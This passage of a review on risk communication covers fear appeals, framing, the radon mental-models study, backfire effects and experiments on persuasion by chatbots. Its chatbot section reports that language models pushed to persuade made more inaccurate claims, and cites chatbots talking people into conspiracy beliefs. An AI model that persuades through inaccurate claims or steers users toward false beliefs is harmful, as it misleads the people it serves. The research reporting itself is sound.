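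Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested the explanation twice in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, and about half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each item. If people rely on feeling when they have no time to think, time pressure should strengthen the link between low risk and high benefit. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that fell just short of significance even on a lenient test.

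Their second experiment was more convincing. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After reading that nuclear power has a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned any benefits.

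Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high risk lowered the ratings of benefit by about one point out of ten, and texts about low risk raised them by 0.7. Texts about high benefit lowered the ratings of risk by 0.6. Contrary to the theory, texts about low benefit did not make people think the technologies were riskier.

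The effect is real in three cases out of four, but neither experiment shows that feeling causes it. Efendić and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. In another experiment by Efendić, with 143 people, summarised in Newswise's *Research Alert*, risk judgements depended more on how easily people recalled examples than on how the examples made them feel. The inverse pattern also disappears in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, where perceived benefit barely predicted perceived risk. Different people rated risk and benefit in that study, so the link may arise mostly when one person judges both.

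A warning can change people's beliefs about things it never mentions. Someone who reads only about the dangers of nuclear power may conclude that it produces little useful electricity. Speakers who want to give people a fair picture should test their messages for this side effect.

### Mental models: the case of household radon

The studies so far explain why people over- or underestimate a hazard, but not which mistaken idea is stopping a particular audience from acting on a given warning. A group at Carnegie Mellon University that included Granger Morgan, Ann Bostrom, Cynthia Atman and Fischhoff developed the mental models method to find that out. One of their first subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published *A Citizen's Guide to Radon*, which encouraged people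 to test their homes.

The group began by drawing an expert diagram of boxes and arrows. It showed how radon gets in through cracks in the cellar, how ventilation and air pressure affect its concentration, how it harms the lungs, and where a householder could interrupt the process. The diagram is meant to separate the facts that matter for a decision from everything else experts know. A householder needs to know that a contractor can keep the gas out, but not the decay chain of uranium.

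The second step was open interviews, which started with a request as vague as "Tell me about radon." The interviewer followed up only on what the person brought up, because a specific question can introduce an idea that the person never had. Later in the session, people sorted photographs, such as one of a supermarket, by whether they had anything to do with radon, and explained why. After twenty or thirty interviews, few new ideas emerged. But that many interviews are too few to show how common a belief is, so the third step was a questionnaire for a larger group, written in the interviewees' own words.

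Many people wrongly believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, apparently reasoning from what they knew about nuclear waste or toxic chemicals. Radon decays within days, so the problem ends once a contractor has stopped more of it from coming in. This mistake matters much more than not knowing what radon is, because it gives a family good reason not to test. They would take a bad result to mean that their house was worthless and that they could do nothing about it.

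The first edition of the EPA's guide did not address this belief. The group drafted two brochures that did and tested them on readers alongside the guide. All three taught simple facts about equally well. But when asked what a homeowner with a high reading could do, 43% of the guide's readers did not know and 9% said that nothing would help. Among readers of the two new brochures, 100% and 96% said to hire a contractor to fix the problem. Morgan reported in 1993 that the EPA had addressed the misconception in the guide's next edition, partly because of these findings.

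This is a large effect for a leaflet, but it was measured on a question that the new brochures were designed to help people answer. The comparison did not show whether readers went on to test or repair their houses. The method also assumes that the experts' diagram is right, which was reasonable for radon. Where experts disagree about how a hazard arises, someone has to decide whose diagram to use, or draw several.

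### What fear appeals do

The radon study raises the question of whether communicators should frighten people, since a householder who is terrified of radon and thinks it is permanent is hardly better off than one who has never heard of it. A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to motivate people to protect themselves. In one of the earliest experiments, in 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. A week later, the mildest lecture had produced a net improvement in habits among 36% of its audience, compared with only 8% for the most frightening, which included pictures of diseased gums. According to the summary in *Appeal to fear in health care*, the researchers described three defensive reactions: people stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or play the threat down.

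Fear worked better when people knew exactly what to do. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. Some booklets only told students to get vaccinated, and 3% of those students did. Others also included a campus map with the health centre marked and asked students to plan when they would go, and 28% of those students got vaccinated. More frightening booklets made no difference to how many students got vaccinated. Each group had only about thirty students, so these percentages are rough.

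In 1992 Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, combined such findings in the extended parallel process model, which is still among the most widely used theories of fear appeals. According to the model, people first judge the threat by its severity (how bad it would be) and their own susceptibility (whether it could happen to them). If either seems negligible, they ignore the message. If the threat seems real, they become afraid and judge their efficacy, which covers both whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out.

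People who think they can protect themselves then try to control the danger, for instance by testing the cellar. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of fear appeals about drinking, describes the alternative as fear control, in which people deal with the unpleasant feeling instead of the danger. They may avoid the subject, decide that the experts exaggerate, or feel manipulated and get angry. The family who believe that radon is permanent are a typical case, because they see a severe threat to themselves and no remedy. The model predicts that a more frightening leaflet would make them less likely to test.

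### The evidence on fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest review of fear appeals. It combines 127 articles covering 248 independent samples and 27,372 people, from experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014. Each experiment compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received no message or a less frightening one, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

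The average effect was d = 0.29, so about 61% of the people who received the fear appeal scored above the comparison group's average. This is small by the usual convention, though larger than many effects in this field. Messages that told people what to do and assured them they could do it had an effect of d = 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without that assurance and advice. Fear appeals also worked better when the threat was severe and likely to affect the reader, and when they recommended doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, instead of keeping up a habit.

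Dolores Albarracín, the senior member of the team, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which appeals to fear backfired. This contradicts much received wisdom. For example, *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* lists the public's bad reaction to fear as an obstacle.

It also contradicts a strong reading of Witte's model, under which a threat without efficacy should make matters worse. Her critics and defenders have argued about this ever since. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reviewed only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. Just six qualified, and in those, threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how Kok and colleagues reopened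 the dispute by arguing that fear appeals work only in rare cases, an argument that drew at least seven published replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

Both sides may be right about the experiments they count. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but much of it concerns what people said shortly after reading a message. The other side addresses the more important question of how people behave, but has only six studies. Evidence on behaviour remains scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured vaccination itself, and it found no difference between a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal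 and one without.

*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road safety experiments from 1990 to 2011, found that threatening advertisements frightened people but had no reliable effect on driving. One possible reason it gives, taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, is that emotions may mostly help people learn from what they have done and only occasionally push them directly into action. If so, the fear of nearly crashing on a bend can teach a driver to take the next one more slowly, but a driver frightened by an actor's crash has no mistake of his own to correct.

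A frightening message can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show parents what vaccines prevent, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. An average effect of 0.29 across hundreds of messages could include a few harmful ones. This is a reason to test a frightening message before publishing it, but not to avoid fear altogether.

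Nearly all of this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves. If only the council can build the flood barrier, a resident can act only by voting, writing letters or attending meetings, and she may reasonably doubt that any of these will get it built. Witte's model suggests that a speaker should explain how such decisions are made and how residents have influenced them before. This is a sensible extrapolation, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

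### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers another argument against frightening people. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986 that people manage their fear of death by holding on to their culture's beliefs and their self-esteem. According to the theory, people who have just thought about death first push the thought away, perhaps by deciding that the danger applies to others. Once they are no longer thinking about death, they defend their worldview more strongly. Some campaigners conclude that people will shut out a warning that mentions death, and a few say the same of messages about human extinction (see the section on AI messages).

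In a typical experiment, participants write about either their own death or a neutral subject such as watching television. After a delay, they judge someone who praises or criticises their country. In a well-known 1994 version, American students who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay. A meta-analysis of 277 experiments by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) found an average correlation of 0.35 (a d of about 0.75), which is very large for such a small treatment.

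The finding has replicated poorly. In Many Labs 4, researchers at 17 laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with 1,550 participants. Some laboratories used a procedure that the original researchers had helped design, but the effect did not appear with either version of the procedure. Defenders of the theory fairly objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, but a d of 0.75 should have been hard to miss in a sample of that size. The published experiments most likely exaggerate the effect greatly, because journals seldom print null results from small studies.

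Many Labs 4 tested how people defend their worldview, not whether they shut out a warning. The fear-appeal experiments are better evidence on the second question, since many of them warned people about fatal diseases. They found that the messages worked on average. Terror management theory therefore gives communicators little reason to avoid the word "death" when the evidence points to death.

### Single victims and stories

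Communicators also often hear the opposite advice, to stop giving figures and show one person's suffering. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one particular person more readily than many anonymous people. In the best-known experiment, by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story appeared to reduce the average donation by almost a dollar.

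Later work has been much less encouraging. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05, or a d of about 0.10. When Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people online, they found no effect. A single victim may still help in some appeals, and the meta-analysis found the most favourable results for photographs of poor children. But a charity that drops its statistics in the hope of doubling its income will probably be disappointed, as will a campaigner who expects one victim of a new technology to persuade people when extensive evidence has not.

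Giving money is also different from believing a claim. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) compared statistics with stories and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on what people intended to do. In a larger meta-analysis, Freling and colleagues (2020) found that statistics were more persuasive on the whole, but stories were more persuasive when the subject was emotionally involving, such as a severe threat to the reader's own health. Many warnings are about such subjects, so risk communicators can't assume that statistics will persuade better than stories.

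Stories last longer in memory than statistics. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) gave people information about the reviews of imaginary products, either as a statistic or as a story about a single review, and asked them to estimate how many of the reviews were positive. A day later, the effect on people's estimates had shrunk by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. Stories can therefore help an honest communicator, but a carelessly chosen one can mislead readers. If an article about flooding combines the figures with the story of a family who drowned in their cellar, readers may soon remember only the family. If most floods in the town ruin carpets and kill nobody, a story about a family who lost their carpets would represent the risk more fairly.

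## How far facts and arguments change minds

Critics of the deficit model hold that giving people facts does little to change their views, and in public debate this often becomes the slogan "facts don't persuade". The slogan covers two questions. Surveys can show whether people who know more science view it more favourably, but it takes an experiment to find out whether reading a new fact changes someone's mind.

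### Knowledge and attitudes in 40 countries

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, addressed the first question with data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries. The surveys included a science quiz, with items such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and questions about attitudes to science or to a particular technology. The researchers analysed the raw data rather than published correlations, because journals may favour striking ones, and adjusted for age, sex and education.

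Across all the surveys, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference, raising an average citizen into the top sixth for scientific knowledge would move her attitude only from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Allum and colleagues made no causal claim, and favourable attitudes may explain part of the link, since people who like science probably read more about it.

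The link between general knowledge and attitudes varied with the subject. It was stronger for science as a whole (0.14), practically absent for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. The negative link may be partly because one environmental item asked whether science can fix the environment without people having to live very differently, which a well-informed person may well doubt. Knowledge of biology and genetics was weakly linked to more favourable attitudes to modified food (about 0.07). A government that wants to win support for modified crops would therefore do better to explain genetics than science in general, though it should not expect either to change attitudes much.

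### Climate change and cultural cognition

The best-known evidence against the deficit model, which attributes public apathy to ignorance, concerns climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested people's knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, meaning their ability to use quantitative information. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for numeracy, whereas the deficit model predicts that they would be more worried.

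Values made far more difference. People who favour social hierarchy and dislike government interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while people who favour equality and collective action rated it at 7.4. The gap was also wider among people with high test scores, because concern rose slightly with scores among the egalitarians (r = 0.08) and fell slightly among the hierarchical individualists (r = −0.12). The pattern was the same for nuclear power.

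Kahan and colleagues explain this by cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. If an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City worries about the climate, his colleagues may avoid him, but his opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. He therefore benefits from believing what they believe, and if he is good at reasoning, he will be better at finding grounds for it. The researchers called this explanation their best provisional understanding and asked for experiments to test it.

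The survey allows other interpretations. The quiz covered electrons and antibiotics, so it doesn't show whether people who understand the greenhouse effect worry more. Ranney and Clark (2016) found that Americans, including conservatives, became more willing to accept climate change after reading about 400 words on how greenhouse gases trap heat. People with high scores may also follow politics more closely and so know better what their own side says about the climate. If so, the wider gap would come from years of different information rather than from biased reasoning. All the correlations with test scores are also tiny compared with the difference of more than four points between the two cultural groups.

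### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to be true instead of the one the evidence best supports. It is hard to demonstrate because people who reject unwelcome evidence often have good reasons for doing so. For example, an astronomer who reads that the sun circles the earth is right to look for the mistake.

Kahan and others tested whether people's politics affect how well they interpret data, using a task with a tempting wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version with invented figures. Among cities that control guns, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities that don't, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of the others, so the figures favour gun control, but someone who compared only 223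 with 107 would conclude the opposite. In the original experiment, with about 1,100 Americans, numerate people did much better than others when the figures concerned a skin cream. When the figures concerned guns, numerate people did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics.

Later studies have mostly failed to confirm that more numerate people are more biased. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but not the numeracy effect. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, discussed whether their study was a convincing replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran a stronger test in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, using a nationally representative American sample and five contentious issues. Participants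 read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. But more numerate participants were more accurate whichever side the result favoured.

Other findings are mixed. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024) reproduced the numeracy effect on immigration policy, but it found no extra polarisation among the numerate and had far fewer participants than planned. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read figures on matters such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns about equally well.

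*Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) argues that even the original effect involves no motivated reasoning, because people's preferences influence whether they calculate but don't distort the calculation. A numerate person who dislikes the answer she sees at first glance does the calculation, while one who likes it stops there.

People seem to judge evidence less critically when they like what it shows, at least on some issues. Support for the claim that better reasoners do this more is now weak. Scientists therefore have little reason to fear that a clear explanation will only give clever opponents better excuses for disagreeing.

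### Moving in parallel

Drawing on a series of randomised experiments, Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that nearly everyone who receives persuasive information moves in the same direction, and by about the same amount. If people simply resisted unwelcome facts, the information would move only those who already half agreed.

Coppock, a political scientist, gave Yale Alumni Magazine the example of evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate. Suppose supporters of free lunches rate the policy at 75 out of 100 and opponents rate it at 35, and that after reading the evidence they rate it at 78 and 38. Both groups now view the policy more favorably, but they are still 40 points apart. Facts can therefore persuade people while political disagreement persists. Kahan's survey is compatible with this, because it measured people's views without testing, as an experiment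 would, how evidence changes them.

The view that evidence can harden people's existing opinions owes much to an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They showed 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it the same two studies, one supporting each side. Both groups thought better of the study that agreed with them, and both reported that their views had become more extreme. But the students were judging their own change of mind, and there was no control group that read something else. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, in which they randomly assigned the evidence participants saw, and found no sign that people moved away from it. People can evidently dislike a piece of evidence and still be moved by it.

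Participants in such experiments read the same text, but outside them supporters and opponents of gun control choose different newspapers, so their views can drift apart even if they all respond to facts in the same way. The experiments also usually change views by a small amount, and Coppock himself claims only that people update "at least a little bit".

### The backfire effect

Some researchers went further and suggested that correcting people can strengthen their false beliefs. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported an experiment in which American students read a mock news story about Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that an official investigation had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion, compared with 32% of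 those who did not. This became known as the backfire effect, and many journalists concluded that fact-checking was useless or even harmful.

The evidence for a backfire effect was always thin. The first comparison involved only 33 conservatives, and in a second experiment by the same researchers, the correction about Iraq no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole, although one about tax cuts did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing issues on which partisans should have been most stubborn. Only the Iraq correction produced anything like a backfire, and that disappeared when they asked about Iraq's weapons in simpler words.

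Nyhan accepted the new findings and worked with Wood and Porter on later experiments. In a 2021 review, he concluded that backfire effects are rare and cannot explain why false beliefs last. He thought the more important explanations were that the effects of corrections fade and that politicians keep repeating the falsehoods.

Some messages may still backfire. The pictures of sick children that strengthened a false belief about vaccines may be one example, although a researcher who examines enough messages and subgroups will find some apparent backfires by chance. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. Information*, reported both backlash and parallel persuasion in a study of public health appeals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Backlash therefore remains possible for some kinds of appeal, but a scientist who corrects a factual error should expect a small improvement.

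### How gains fade

Most message tests end a few minutes after people finish reading. In *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) surveyed the same Americans about climate change in four waves, with 2,898 people taking part in the last. They randomly varied the articles people saw along the way, which included coverage of climate science, coverage of the dispute between the political parties, and opinion pieces that cast doubt on the science.

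Immediately after reading the science coverage, people held more accurate beliefs and were more supportive of government action. Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused climate change also shifted, as Coppock's account would predict. Both gains, which Porter called "fleeting", shrank with time. Sceptical opinion pieces also weakened them, but coverage of partisan conflict did not. According to George Washington University's *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (2022), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief after reading the sceptical pieces.

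The sceptical pieces were arguments too, and they did damage because readers respond to arguments, including bad ones. Their effect therefore does not show that prejudice wins in the end. News about politicians squabbling contained less to persuade anybody, which may be why it did no comparable harm. The experiment does not show whether years of coverage would have a lasting effect, because reading a few articles is a poor approximation of reading a newspaper every day.

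Repeating a claim probably makes people more likely to believe it, whichever side it supports. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), people who accept climate science rated repeated claims as truer than new ones. The increase was about the same for scientific claims as for sceptical ones.

Facts also change some outcomes on the ladder more than others. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics each read one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or a control article. The climate articles strengthened their belief that the problem is urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, but an index that also counted support for policies, personal actions and donations rose by only 0.07. Similarly, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific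 consensus on climate change* found that messages about the consensus corrected misperceptions but did not directly raise support for public action.

### Arguments from a chatbot

An article gives every reader the same argument, though their objections may differ. Chatbots let researchers test what happens when the argument answers a person's own reasons. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they saw for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory or, for a control group, to discuss something else.

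Participants' belief in their conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. Most participants still leaned towards their theory, but even a partial change matters because conspiracy believers are commonly thought to be unmoved by facts. When the same team later told a model to persuade people without facts or evidence, the effect disappeared.

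*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of political argument, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) with several universities. In the test, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved their ratings about 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model.

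The researchers also randomly varied the strategy they told the models to use. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than simply telling the models to be persuasive, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences. Persuasion researchers had recommended both methods. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across the strategies, models that made more checkable claims persuaded more.

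The extra claims were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way made the smaller models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Falsehood did not seem to help, because a model instructed to invent information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and move on to weaker material. Human campaigners can also be tempted to add weak arguments when they run out of good ones.

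*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. The chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. Their advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Human persuaders who said they relied mostly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

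These results favour argument over technique, but they do not show that people weigh arguments well. How much listeners suspected their partner of lying was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. Some may have taken the number of points as a sign of a strong case. The short, slow chatbot also differed from the fast one in ways other than the number of claims it made. People can use chatbots to argue for either side, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which chatbots talked people into conspiracy beliefs.

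Political opinions also drifted back much further than conspiracy beliefs did.

| Experiment | Effect at first | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, chatbot on conspiracy theories | Belief down by about 20% | About the same after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o on politics | About 10 points | 36–42% of the effect after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), chatbots on politics | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
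| The same experiments, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |

One possible reason is that people rarely hear new arguments for an old conspiracy theory, whereas they regularly hear both sides of a tax debate. The follow-ups also came at different times, so the rows are not strictly comparable. All these conversations took place in studies that paid participants, and those in the 2026 experiments on attitudes lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters will talk to a stranger or a chatbot for that long about a subject that doesn't interest them.

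### What "facts don't persuade" gets right and wrong

The slogan is wrong about what happens when people read a relevant, well-supported argument. Most of them, including opponents, shift their views a little toward it, and in conversation people can shift a good deal. Toomey and Elliott's claim that persuasion fails in practice is therefore too strong when the disagreement is about a fact.

The slogan that facts don't change minds is useful mainly as a warning to people planning campaigns. Accurate information often fails to change decisions, as the argument for learning persuasion assumes. This happens more often because people never see the information, forget it or hear a reply to it the following week than because they are too biased to listen, which is the usual explanation. Others accept the information but still oppose the policy for reasons it doesn't address.

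If residents doubt that the river will flood, their council should therefore find out why, answer those doubts with evidence it has checked, and answer them again shortly before the vote.

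## How framing works and where it stops working

Residents who know the facts about a flood barrier may still respond to how someone presents them. Equivalence framing gives the same facts in different words, as when one councillor says the barrier will keep nine houses in ten dry and another says it will leave one in ten to flood. Emphasis framing puts forward different aspects of a matter, as when one councillor talks about safety and the other about taxes. Unlike with the two flood figures, listeners can't work out one of these messages from the other, so either may tell them something new.

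When residents support the barrier in one wording and oppose it in an equivalent one, the wording has determined their answer. A speech about taxes that lowers their support may have done so by reminding them of a good reason to oppose the barrier. The better-known experiments test equivalence framing, but most campaigns rely on emphasis framing.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under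 the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first programme. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a sensible person could prefer either the certainty or the gamble. The problem is that people's preferences depended on the wording.

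### Why the wording changes the choice

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their model of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The word "saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests a reference point of no deaths, so every death is a loss. People also become less sensitive to each additional gain or loss as the total grows. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses.

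In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles for money. A gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25x^0.88. Nobody has shown that these numbers fit choices about human lives, but they illustrate how the reversal can arise. The table leaves out the way people weight probabilities.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
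| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Certain programme |
| Deaths, before the multiplier | 400^0.88 ≈ 195 | 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186 | Gamble (smaller loss) |
| Deaths, after the multiplier | −439 | −418 | Gamble (smaller loss) |

Saving 200 people feels like more than a third of saving 600, so people tend to choose the certain programme in the first wording. Losing 400 feels like more than two-thirds of losing 600, so they tend to choose the gamble in the second.

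The multiplier stands for loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. It applies to both options in the second wording, so it doesn't affect which one people prefer. The disease problem therefore doesn't support the advice, which communicators often hear, to describe a danger in terms of losses because losses hurt more. Experiments on actual health messages give that advice little support either. Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen (2007) combined 93 studies that compared two kinds of messages about preventing disease, those describing the benefits of following the advice and those describing the disadvantages of ignoring it. The average difference was a correlation of 0.03, or a d of about 0.06, in favour of the messages about benefits.

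The formula also suggests that wording reverses a choice only when the options are close. Suppose the certain programme still saves 200 people, but the gamble's chance of saving everyone varies. If someone's values fit the formula exactly, the wording will change her choice only when that chance is between 30% and 38%. Below 30% she takes the certain programme in both wordings, and above 38% she gambles in both. Tversky and Kahneman set the chance at 33%, within this range. They also thought that people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which would widen the range.

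Wording can also make partial protection look complete. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when they read that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains with identical symptoms than when they read that it worked in half of all cases. People seem to value removing a risk altogether more than reducing a larger one by the same amount.

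### Replications and rival explanations

The framing effect in the disease problem has replicated well, though at about half its original size. The original percentages correspond to a d of about 1.2. Many Labs, a replication project, found 0.60. Later, Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries, tested between March and May 2020. A 2019 replication in *Online panels in social science research* found a clear effect in every sample, including one of workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

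DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, examined a flaw in the original wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, while the gamble's description covers everyone. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults four such choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Some read the usual wording, and others read descriptions that stated both the good and bad parts of each option.

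| Experiment | Chose the certain option, gain wording | Chose the certain option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 72% | 22% |
| *Online panels in social science research*, Mechanical Turk workers | 74% | 41% |
| DeKay, usual wording | 76% | 53% |
| DeKay, both parts spelled out | 75% | 65% |

In DeKay's experiment, a small majority preferred the certain option even with the usual loss wording, so the frame changed many people's choices but not which option the majority preferred. Complete descriptions reduced the difference between the frames from 24 points to 10. The health official could therefore remove much of the effect of her wording, but probably not all, by reporting both the lives saved and the lives lost.

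Researchers disagree about why incomplete wording matters. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better and choosing it reasonable. David Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly", and the difference between the wordings shrank to 59% against 43%. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported on the research blog Data Colada that when they repeated his experiment with about two and a half times as many people, they found a strong effect even with "exactly". Another explanation is that people compare how good the descriptions sound, and an option that mentions only survivors sounds better than a gamble that mentions both survivors and deaths. A version of this account fitted DeKay's data best, while prospect theory does not specify how people interpret an incomplete description.

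A frame may also affect which reasons people think of first. According to query theory, people look for reasons in favour of one option and then the other, and find more for whichever they consider first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) found that changing the order in which people considered reasons cut a frame's effect on choice from d = 0.92 to 0.39.

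Tversky and Kahneman had already shown that people can avoid some of these errors when someone combines the options for them. They gave 150 people two decisions about money at once, and 73% picked a pair of options that had the same odds as another available pair but left them $10 worse off whatever happened. When 86 other people saw the combined outcomes for each pair, all of them chose the better one.

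None of this shows that wording changes what people do about a real disease. Rachev and colleagues found that people who reported following Covid-19 precautions were no more or less susceptible to the frame, and took this as a sign that framing public messages might have limited effects. The inference is weak, because they varied the wording of an imaginary programme, not of the advice on precautions.

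### How emphasis changes an opinion

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two American political scientists, describe emphasis framing with a simple sum:

attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

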